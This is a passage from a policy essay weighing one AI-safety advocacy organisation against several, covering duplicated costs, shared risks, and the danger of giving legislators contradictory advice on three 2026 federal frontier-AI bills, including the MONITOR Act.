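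Separate organisations also duplicate costs. If each needs $1 million a year for an office, lawyers and senior staff, a yearly budget of $10 million leaves $9 million for campaigning with one organisation, but only $5 million with five. Experienced people may be harder to find than money, and five new groups would compete for the same few. Leicht himself says a new group needs senior staff with good reputations in Washington, as well as time to build a record and test its messages.

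Concentration is also risky, because one mistake can damage the whole field. In Leicht's account, the leading safety groups all bet that waiting would bring better terms than the Great American AI Act. By early December 2026 that bet looked better than it had when he wrote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. But if Republicans had won the midterms, the same groups might all have been left without a good bill. Having many organisations doesn't remove this danger if they share donors, since a scandal about one donor could hurt them all.

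Several groups could also give legislators contradictory advice about the three bills. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. If one safety group called that requirement essential and another called it unworkable, an undecided senator could use their disagreement as a reason to support none of the bills. The groups could reduce this risk by jointly backing what the three bills have in common and arguing separately about the approval requirement.
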